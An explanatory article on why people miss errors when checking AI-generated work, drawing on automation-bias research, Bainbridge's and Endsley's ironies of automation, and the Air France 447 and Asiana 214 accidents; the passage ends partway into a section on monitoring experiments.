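# How People Check AI-Generated Work: Training, Interface Design and Situational Awareness

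## What it means to supervise an automated system

Supervising AI-generated work means reading, correcting and approving what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Doctors now do this with messages to patients, programmers with code, lawyers with briefs, and many office workers with letters and summaries. The relevant research began in the mid-twentieth century, when specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began examining pilots and plant operators who monitor automatic equipment and step in when it fails. They have found that capable, well-motivated people often miss the failures. Training and interface design are the usual remedies, but whether either can work depends on what the supervisor has to know and do.

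In automation, a machine does the task and a person at most supervises the result, whereas in augmentation, a person still does the task and makes the judgments with a machine's help. The same program can be used for both. For example, it can write a letter for an employee to approve, or it can look up the relevant contract clause while the employee writes.

### A letter waiting for approval

Suppose a repairs officer at a housing association is checking a reply that an AI system has drafted from a tenant's email, the repair log and the tenancy agreement. The tenant wrote that the boiler had failed and added, near the end of a long email, that the carbon monoxide alarm went off twice last week. The draft apologises and says that an engineer will come within 28 days, as the agreement provides, and that there is no charge. But the agreement allows 28 days only for ordinary repairs and three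 for a loss of heating, and the draft doesn't mention the alarm.

Both faults are silent errors, which leave the output looking complete and trigger no warning. To find them, the officer must know or suspect that heating has its own deadline, read the tenant's email to the end, and understand what a carbon monoxide alarm implies. It would also help to know how this system tends to go wrong, for instance that it often picks up a general rule but misses the exception.

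The officer needs situational awareness (also written "situation awareness"). The standard account of it comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her 1988 definition, which appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting "their status in the near future". In the letter, the first level is noticing that "within 28 days" is a claim that could be false. The second is understanding whether the claim fits the agreement. The third is foreseeing that, if the letter goes out, a family will wait four weeks without heating beside a boiler that may be leaking poisonous gas.

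Each level can fail separately. One officer may read "28 days" without noticing that it is a claim. Another may notice the claim and open the agreement, but stop reading at the general clause. A third may know that the figure is wrong but leave it uncorrected as a minor detail, without having considered how it would affect the tenant.

Researchers developed the concept of situational awareness for changing situations such as air combat. Unlike a pilot, an officer checking a letter can stop and reread it. One finding still applies to the officer. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situational awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. An officer's sincere report of having checked the letter properly is therefore weak evidence that the letter is right.

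### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, is the classic statement of the argument that supervision is harder than it looks. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

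Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. Their knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

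A supervisor also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a process by hand used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Somebody who has only been watching an automatic system lacks that feel. Researchers call this being "out of the loop", which means having lost track of a task's state because a machine has been doing it. The repairs officer who used to learn each tenant's case by writing the reply now approves a draft without getting to know the case.

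Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but it is unclear who will notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her most serious point was that managers install the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this task "impossible" where the system was installed because human judgment was inadequate, since the operator then has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

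Not all of this applies to checking a pile of drafts. The half-hour limit is for displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas each letter gives the officer something to do. The officer can also check a deadline against a document without matching the computer's speed. But the argument about knowledge applies almost fully, because an officer who never writes the letters has few chances to learn that heating has its own deadline.

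Bainbridge's proposals have lasted as well as her diagnosis. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also wanted computers to make decisions using methods and at a pace that an operator could follow, even if this made them less efficient. She observed that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice on the job.

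### Endsley's ironies of AI

Endsley's 2023 article applies this line of thought to machine learning. It rests on what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She adds five ironies to this conundrum.

The first irony is that AI is "still not that intelligent", so people must be available to make up for its shortcomings. Endsley was judging the ChatGPT of early 2023, and later systems have made much of that judgment outdated. The other four ironies do not depend on it, because they grow stronger as AI improves.

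According to the second irony, the more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the less people understand it. People use a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works and where it fails, to decide what to pay attention to. Machine learning doesn't produce a list of rules they could build this picture from, and each change to the system can make the picture outdated. The third irony is that automation can lower people's awareness without their sensing it, so they may not slow down and look for more information as they normally would when they lose track. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

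The fourth irony is that greater intelligence makes a system's limits and biases harder to see, while people cannot judge it independently. They anchor on its recommendation and gather evidence with that recommendation in mind. The officer who has read "28 days" opens the agreement looking for 28 days and finds it. The fifth is that the more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how far to trust it. A confident paragraph hides a statement's source, its date and any conflict in the evidence, which people ordinarily use to decide how much to believe.

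Endsley infers these problems from decades of automation research, much of it on flying and driving, rather than from measurements of people reading AI prose. She doesn't treat them as inevitable, and points to two meta-analyses in which systems that made their workings visible to users improved situational awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems.

### Two kinds of error, and two habits behind them

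If the officer approves the letter with its 28 days, that is an error of commission, which means acting on wrong output from the system. Doing nothing about the carbon monoxide alarm because the draft raised no concern would be an error of omission, which means failing to act because the system gave no warning. Psychologists trace both errors to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a definition of this bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

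*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how strongly people can be drawn to rely on an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map in a simulated flight. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

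The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was especially good. Afterwards, they estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. They had also been warned that the aid was fallible, and they remembered the warning. This suggests that such warnings in training may do little to change behavior.

Complacency is the related habit of checking a usually reliable system less often than its failures warrant. An inspector can sensibly sample a good machine less often than a bad one, and is complacent only when sampling it less than its remaining failures justify. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that experiments have found it in experts as well as novices. An officer who has to check forty drafts while answering the telephone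 faces this kind of competition for attention.

*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure includes anyone who has ever done this, even for something trivial, so it is little help in estimating how often important work goes unchecked.

### How checking differs from writing

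Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that approving AI-generated work is mentally demanding, even though the machine has done the writing. She uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort it takes to establish whether AI output is accurate and appropriate.

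A person writing a letter to a tenant generally knows it is finished when it answers the tenant's questions. Someone checking an AI-generated letter has no natural stopping point, because they do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. If they find nothing, the letter may be correct, or they may have read it carelessly. Feigh compares the work to airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones.

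People also remember what they produce far better than what they only read, according to a meta-analysis of 86 studies that Feigh cites. The officer who writes a reply has to look up the deadline in the agreement, but the officer who reads a drafted reply can finish the letter without opening the agreement.

Feigh adds that checking takes time as well as mental effort, because finding an error starts a new round of correction and rechecking, and that people become less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix requires. Checking can also be demotivating, because a morning of it may establish only that nothing was wrong, which feels like no progress. Bainbridge had already cited a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

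Feigh thinks the underlying problem is what the engineer David Woods described in 1985 as a double bind between responsibility and authority. In practice, the automation determines what the letter will contain, but the officer is responsible for it. Feigh's article is a specialist's commentary on other people's studies, and she says they don't establish a universal "tax" on AI output. They do, however, undermine the practice of measuring productivity by how fast the first draft appears.

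The burden of checking depends partly on how the organization sets up the task. If the system drafts only from a fixed set of documents, the checker compares the draft with known sources instead of facing what *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI-made study materials, calls "an open-ended space of claims". The officer then has three documents to consult. But finding support for each sentence in the letter will never reveal that it omits the alarm. To catch that, the officer has to start from the tenant's email and look for what the draft leaves out.

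### What fluent text no longer reveals

The quality of the prose used to help readers judge the work. A clerk who did not understand the repair rules would often write a letter that showed it, with a vague sentence where the deadline should be or a phrase copied from the wrong template. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains that articulate prose took education and editorial labor, so readers could reasonably treat polish as a sign of care. AI has made polished prose almost effortless to produce, but readers go on trusting it as though it still took that labor, which the paper calls the "Fluency Trap". Feigh notes that this habit is hard to break partly because people find easily read material more credible.

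Two large datasets show that writing has become a less reliable signal of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before journal review, and found that AI use had reversed the relationship between the complexity of a paper's writing and its quality. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labor platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to work histories, which the tool could not improve.

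Both studies concern readers judging a stranger, which is a different task from finding one wrong number in a letter. But they show that style is now much weaker evidence of the work behind it. To a checker, every sentence looks equally sound. The employers' response suggests looking for evidence outside the text instead.

### The arithmetic of escaped errors

How much a checker's lapses matter depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let N be the number of drafts, e the error rate (the share of drafts that contain an error) and c the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the human checker corrects. Then:

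Errors that escape = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system drafts 1,000 letters. It makes an error in 10% of them and the officer catches 70% of the errors, so 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 30 wrong letters go out. The association then buys a system with an error rate of 2%. Because errors are now rarer, the officer grows less watchful and catches only 20% of them. Out of another 1,000 letters, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16 wrong ones go out, which is fewer than before even though the officer catches a smaller share of the errors.

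Even if the officer had approved every letter from the new system unread, 20 errors would have escaped, fewer than the 30 under the old system. An improvement in the AI lets more errors through only when the share of errors that the checker misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the new system's error rate had been 5%, the officer would have had to catch 40% of the errors to match the old result.

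The change is still discouraging for the officer, who corrects 4 errors instead of 70. Each batch takes 50 hours to read at three minutes a letter, so the officer spends about 43 minutes per error caught with the old system and twelve and a half hours with the new one. The officer also learns less from finding no error in a letter. This lowered the chance that the letter contained one from 10% to 3.2% with the old system, but lowers it only from 2% to 1.6% with the new one.

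The students in Skitka's study showed this trade-off in practice. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 on average, compared with 72 for those without it. They lost about half of that advantage on the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, but still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7.

Such totals count all errors equally, but sixteen letters that ignore a carbon monoxide alarm are worse than thirty with a wrong date. An average can improve while rare, serious failures become more common. The formula also keeps N constant. If the association sends twice as many letters because the system is better, 32 errors escape and the improvement is lost.

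Checkers also introduce errors. A false correction is a change that turns correct AI output into an error, as when an officer who half remembers the rules changes a correct "three days" to "28 days". With the new system, 980 of the 1,000 draft letters are correct. If the officer spoils five of those and repairs four of the faulty ones, the association would have sent fewer faulty letters by leaving the drafts unchanged.

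The aim of supervision is calibrated reliance, which means accepting each output if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. Knowing the system's error rate is not enough to achieve this. An officer who knows that 98% of the drafts are sound, and approves them all, catches none of the errors.

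## Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the retraining of airline pilots

An airliner's recorders preserve much of what the instruments showed, what the pilots said and how they moved the controls. Investigators can therefore compare what a crew could have known at each moment with what it did, which is rarely possible when someone checks an AI-generated letter. The crews of Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013 lost track of what their aircraft were doing while the aircraft could still fly safely. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. On the Asiana flight, the automation stopped controlling the aircraft's speed and none of the pilots noticed.

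### Air France 447: the first minute

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that search teams had raised from the seabed in May 2011.

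The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. His colleague, who was 37 and had 4,479 hours on it, was responsible for monitoring the flight and dealing with failures. They expected turbulence, so they had warned the cabin crew and turned slightly left after checking the weather radar. Neither mentioned that ice crystals could disable the speed sensors, although they had access to information about earlier incidents of this kind.

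The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which air pressure builds up. Shortly after 2:10 a.m. (UTC), ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed readings no longer matched, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law", in which they keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to an "alternate law" without that protection. In a stall, the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

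An alarm and a light signaled that the autopilot had disconnected. The faulty speed readings were much less noticeable, and the copilots probably didn't see at first that the control law had changed. They knew one of them had to fly by hand, but not why. The pilot flying said he had the controls. He moved his sidestick sharply left and right to level the wings and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, far more than is safe at that altitude.

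The BEA suggested that the pilot may have first pulled back on the stick because he was startled, the ice had made his altimeter read about 300 feet too low, and he had been wanting to climb for some time. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling.

About four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded briefly, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" The investigators think he probably heard the warning but judged it irrelevant. He could not easily see his colleague's sidestick inputs, and he may have believed the aircraft was still in normal law, where such a warning would make little sense.

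Eleven seconds after the disconnection, he said, "we've lost the speeds". He was right, and the crew should then have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to switch off the remaining automatic aids and set the nose angle and engine power to known values that keep the aircraft level even if nobody knows its speed. Neither copilot called for it. Each had practiced it in an A330 simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise, unlike the situation over the Atlantic, took place just after takeoff, in normal law, with no alarms going off.

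Instead, the monitoring pilot began reading out messages from a central screen that lists failures and the actions they require. The messages covered the loss of autothrust, the change of control law and a maximum speed to stay below. None of them mentioned the airspeed readings, even though the flight-control computers had already detected that these were inconsistent. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems that "fail obviously". It was obvious that the autopilot had disconnected but not why, and the crew needed to know the cause to choose the right procedure.

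### The stall

The monitoring pilot soon noticed that they were climbing and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot probably thought the correction was under way, since he went back to looking for the fault. He switched the right-hand display to a different speed source, which unintentionally prolonged the false reading in front of the pilot flying. He then started calling the captain.

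Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on again, this time for 54 seconds. The warning is a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall" and a cricket-like sound. The aircraft was probably also shaking from buffet, the vibration that accompanies a stall. The pilot flying applied full power and pulled the nose up further. Neither copilot mentioned the warning or the shaking.

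The recordings give only clues to what he was thinking. He may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. In cruise, the displays showed the upper speed limit about ten knots above the current speed and the lower limit about thirty knots below it, and pilots also associate vibration with excessive speed. At one point he said he had the impression they "have speed". Full power and a nose-up angle of about 12 degrees also resembled the stall drill for takeoff, which he may have remembered without registering that it was meant for low altitude.

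Two features of the cockpit could have supported his mistake. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. It then reappeared without anyone switching it on and at times indicated that the nose should go up. The altitude alert, a chord that sounds when the aircraft leaves its selected altitude, had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and both pilots may have stopped hearing alarms.

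Within about a minute of the disconnection, the ice had cleared and all three speed displays showed 185 knots, about 90 knots slower than before the failure. The original fault had ended, but the crew never regained a correct understanding of the situation. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

When the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the altimeter read about 35,000 feet, close to its reading when he left, but the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning relies on sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and the computers reject those readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again.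 At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilots had much of the information they needed for perception, the first level of situational awareness, including usable readings of nose angle and engine power and a stall warning. They lacked the second level, an understanding of how these fitted together. They also failed at the third, prediction, because neither foresaw that a steep climb at that altitude would quickly reduce their speed.

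### Asiana 214 and mode confusion

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear and, according to Roger Cox, who investigated the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the automation worked as its designers intended.

The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain who was training on the 777 and had 33 hours on it, as AIN's *Asiana 214* reported from the board's hearing. His instructor had 3,200 hours on the 777 but had only recently qualified as an instructor. The crew had to make a visual approach, judging the descent largely by eye instead of following a radio beam. The trainee told investigators that he was "very concerned" about this but felt unable to refuse because other pilots were accepting such approaches, according to Claims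 Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013).

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains how the automatic speed control came to be off. The aircraft was too high, and to bring it down the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a set speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.

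None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. They expected the autothrottle to maintain the approach speed, and Cox writes that each told investigators shortly afterward that it should have.

Asiana required crews to confirm at 500 feet that an approach was stable. At that height, Flight 214's engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Either fact should have prompted the crew to abandon the landing. Two other indications looked reassuring, but Flight Safety Foundation calls them deceptive. The runway lights would have shown the aircraft only slightly high, and the airspeed was 137 knots, which was the target for the approach, but it was still falling. The crew recognized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

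Mode confusion means believing that an automated system is doing one thing when its current mode makes it do another. It can arise because people miss a mode change or because they misunderstand how the system works, and this crew did both. They did not notice that the mode had changed to HOLD. Watching the display more carefully solves only that problem, because a pilot who misunderstood the system might have seen the word without knowing that nothing was now controlling the speed.

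The repairs officer could have the same problem with a drafting program that answers from the tenancy agreement but falls back on general knowledge when it can't open the file. The letters would look alike, so an officer who thinks the program has read the agreement would have no particular reason to check the 28 days.

### What the investigators blamed

Each investigation attributed the accident partly to the crew, partly to their training and partly to the design of the aircraft's systems. Both looked for causes, and the BEA states explicitly that it does not apportion blame.

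| | BEA on Air France 447 | NTSB on Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Excessive control inputs; no use of the airspeed procedure; weak correction of the climb; failure to recognize the stall | Poor management of the descent; accidental loss of automatic speed control; poor monitoring of airspeed; a late attempt to climb away; fatigue |
| Training | No practice at high altitude in hand flying or the airspeed procedure; little experience of stall warnings | Too little training in visual approaches; poor teaching of how the automation works |
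| Design | No message about the inconsistent airspeeds; no visual stall cue once the speed limits had disappeared; potentially misleading flight director bars | Complex autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's manuals described inadequately |

The French investigators compared seventeen similar events to see whether a different crew would have behaved the same way. They found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and often thought the stall warning was false. Air France pilots had reported nine such incidents in the year before the accident, seven of them with stall warnings, and the airline found six more in its flight data afterward. The industry had responded mainly by planning better airspeed probes, and nobody had systematically asked why crews weren't using the procedure. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 departed.

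This makes it hard to treat the copilots' confusion as a personal failing, but it doesn't explain as well why one of them kept pulling back on the sidestick, which turned a minute without reliable airspeed readings into a stall.

Experts have also disagreed about how well an ordinary crew should cope with losing all airspeed readings. European regulators classified this failure as "major", a category that assumes pilots can manage it. The BEA concluded that this accident did not support the classification's assumptions about human behavior. Test pilots from the European regulator then tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the original rating. But they knew the probes were about to fail, so their performance is poor evidence of how a surprised crew would respond at night.

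Asiana 214 was more disputed. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but said the pilots had reasonably relied on the autothrottle and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain a safe speed. KQED reported that US and European regulators had previously warned Boeing about the problem. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the safety board, cited evidence that even experienced people misunderstood the system. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA test pilot flying a 787, which has a similar system, had told investigators that he did not understand the feature. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was widely known. According to AIN, Cox countered that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s.

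Thirty years of service counts in the design's favor, since most crews notice a falling speed whatever the autothrottle is doing, but it is weak evidence that pilots understand the system. They could hold the wrong belief for an entire career without encountering a situation that exposed it. Sumwalt also said that an Asiana instructor knew of at least three earlier cases in which the logic had confused pilots, and AIN reported that the airline apparently did not change its training in response.

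The NTSB named the crew's actions as the probable cause and listed the complexity of the systems only as a contributing factor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

### How airlines changed their training

Air France changed its training and procedures before the final report appeared. In the summer of 2009 it gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, which included flying by hand at high altitude in alternate law and approaching a stall with the warning sounding. That September, Airbus recommended similar exercises to the airlines using its aircraft. Air France also began requiring a captain going to rest to designate the copilot who takes over, which the captain of flight 447 had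 done only implicitly. It began introducing a decision-making method in which the copilot speaks first and the captain then decides.

The BEA asked European regulators to make stall recovery and hand flying part of regular training, including at high altitude. Pilots had previously experienced stalls mostly at low altitude, in demonstrations they expected. This instruction is part of upset training, which teaches pilots to prevent and recover from unintended extreme attitudes or speeds. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators had already written a manual on the subject and updated it in 2008, so a lack of written guidance wasn't the main problem. A later circular on stalls from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended realistic simulator scenarios and repeated training throughout a pilot's career.

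Surprise was harder to teach. The French investigators found that pilots largely knew the simulator scenarios in advance, so the exercises gave them no experience of being startled or of working together while confused. They recommended building surprise into the exercises. This has a limit, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong even if they don't know what.

Other changes concerned the pilot who isn't flying. Aviation used to call this person the "pilot not flying", but the usual term is now "pilot monitoring", which names the pilot's task. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, named Air France 447 and Asiana 214 among its leading examples of poor monitoring, and faulted airlines' policies and training as well as the crews.

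The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gives airlines guidance on defining pilots' monitoring duties. An important one is the call-out, in which one pilot says aloud what has changed so that the other can check it. The crew of Air France 447 never called out the changes in the flight director's mode. After Asiana 214, the NTSB told the airline to reinforce its call-outs when pilots operate the autopilot's controls. But a call-out wouldn't have been enough on that flight unless one of the pilots also knew what HOLD meant.

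Procedures are also of little use if crews don't follow them. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, an earlier set of recommendations, called for research into when and why crews don't follow procedures, especially those for monitoring and cross-checking.

The FAA had meanwhile begun encouraging pilots to fly by hand more often. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* traces this effort from a 2013 safety alert, which the agency updated in 2017, to a broader circular. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) combines four subjects that used to be taught separately: hand flying, managing automated systems, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height). Both accidents show why combining them makes sense, since each crew lost control of the aircraft's speed while attending to something else.

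The circular encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, according to passages quoted in *AC 120-123*, a post by bLizZuE on a pilots' forum. It also suggests practicing with different combinations of aids, for instance with the autothrottle on but the autopilot and flight director off. This would give pilots experience with partial automation, the condition in which the Asiana crew went wrong. But circulars of this kind are only advice, which airlines do not have to follow.

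### Which skills fade

Older research suggested that handling the controls might not be the skill that pilots lose, which would weaken the case for more hand flying. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The pilots had largely kept their ability to read the instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognizing abnormal situations.

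*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation. All had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying at the start of their careers, but only two said they now flew without any automatic aids at least sometimes.

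The pilots' manual flying was rusty but mostly sound. On approach, without autopilot or flight director, they made few serious errors and corrected them quickly. In a result relevant to Asiana 214, pilots who broke off a landing and flew by hand with the autothrottle and flight director still on strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed 12 times out of 32, compared with twice when they flew without those aids. The researchers thought the hectic pace of this maneuver had overwhelmed some pilots. But from an earlier phase of the flight, they also suspected that pilots might not fully understand the autothrottle when the autopilot is off.

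The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the planned route and shows the aircraft on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment. Nearly all could still operate it, but six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, seven misjudged when to abandon it, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one of the sixteen completed the exercise without any such error. Casner described the task to Inside Science as building a mental picture of the flight, relying on it and updating it.

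The researchers then introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them. In one test, they blocked the pressure system so that every airspeed display showed a false speed, similar to what happened on Air France 447. All sixteen pilots said something was wrong, and fifteen diagnosed the problem. But fifteen also followed the false speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first such warning, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots got between four and thirteen stall warnings before resolving the problem.

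These pilots did better than the crew of flight 447, since most at least pushed the nose down. They may have been more alert to trouble than a crew in the middle of the night, because they had agreed to take part in an experiment. However, the researchers had told each pilot's copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions, which made the tests harder than real flying.

Roughly every two minutes while the pilots flew, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the idea that skills last longer in pilots who follow what the automation is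 doing. But the study had only sixteen pilots, and weaker pilots may both let their minds wander more and make more mistakes. The study showed that certain skills were weak, but it could not measure how far each pilot's skills had declined because it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers.

Pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument failures during their regular training did no better in any of the three failure tests than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults. Similarly, both copilots on flight 447 had practiced the right procedure but didn't connect it with their situation. Practicing varied and unfamiliar faults would probably prepare pilots better than repeating the same exercise.

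The study also suggests that hand flying under the flight director's guidance isn't enough to maintain a pilot's instrument-reading skills, because the flight director has already calculated what to do. Practice should include the thinking that the automation normally does. The researchers also proposed teaching pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubted how well people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails, a difficulty also seen in laboratory monitoring experiments.

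There is good evidence that pilots need to practice diagnosis and navigation as well as handling. It is less clear that the new programs provide enough of this practice or have reduced accidents. Aviation has better guidance on the problem than it did at the time of Air France 447, but has not solved it. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the FAA, when drafting its flightpath guidance, cited persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation. In 2025, aviation researchers were still describing a decline in manual skills, which they saw in both incident statistics and experiments.

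### How far the comparison goes

A person editing an AI-generated draft is in some ways better placed than these pilots. The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds between the first alarm and the continuous stall warning, and they were startled, in the dark, and flying an aircraft that was hard to handle. The repairs officer can put a letter aside and come back to it later, so training for surprise has little to offer an editor. Practice in diagnosing unfamiliar faults seems more relevant, and so does the question of which skills fade without use, which now concerns doctors and programmers too.

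The editor's difficulty is closer to Asiana 214 than to Air France 447, because a drafting program that stops following the agreement keeps producing letters without any warning of the errors in them. The Asiana crew at least had an airspeed display, independent of the autothrottle, that would have exposed the fault if they had looked at it.

An editor often lacks independent instruments of this kind. The procedure for unreliable airspeed works because pilots can still read nose angle and engine power when the probes ice over. The repairs officer can use the tenancy agreement in a similar way. But a manager who receives an AI-generated summary of a market may have nothing to compare it with unless they repeat the research. Asking the same program whether its summary is correct is not an independent check, because it may repeat the same mistakes.

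People do not always use a second source when they have one. Casner and colleagues gave sixteen pilots a faulty altimeter while other altimeters in the cockpit still worked. Five pilots showed no sign of consulting the working ones, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the eleven who did cross-check also strayed, so cross-checking helped only if the pilot then worked out which reading to believe.

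## Why people miss rare faults in monitoring and baggage screening

Accident investigators mostly study flights that went wrong, so their reports are little help in estimating how often people overlook a fault. Laboratory researchers can create the faults themselves and count the misses. In monitoring experiments, a person supervises a machine that is meant to detect problems. In visual search experiments, a person looks through many images for a rare target, as airport screeners do. Checking AI drafts involves a little of both tasks.

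### Steady automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

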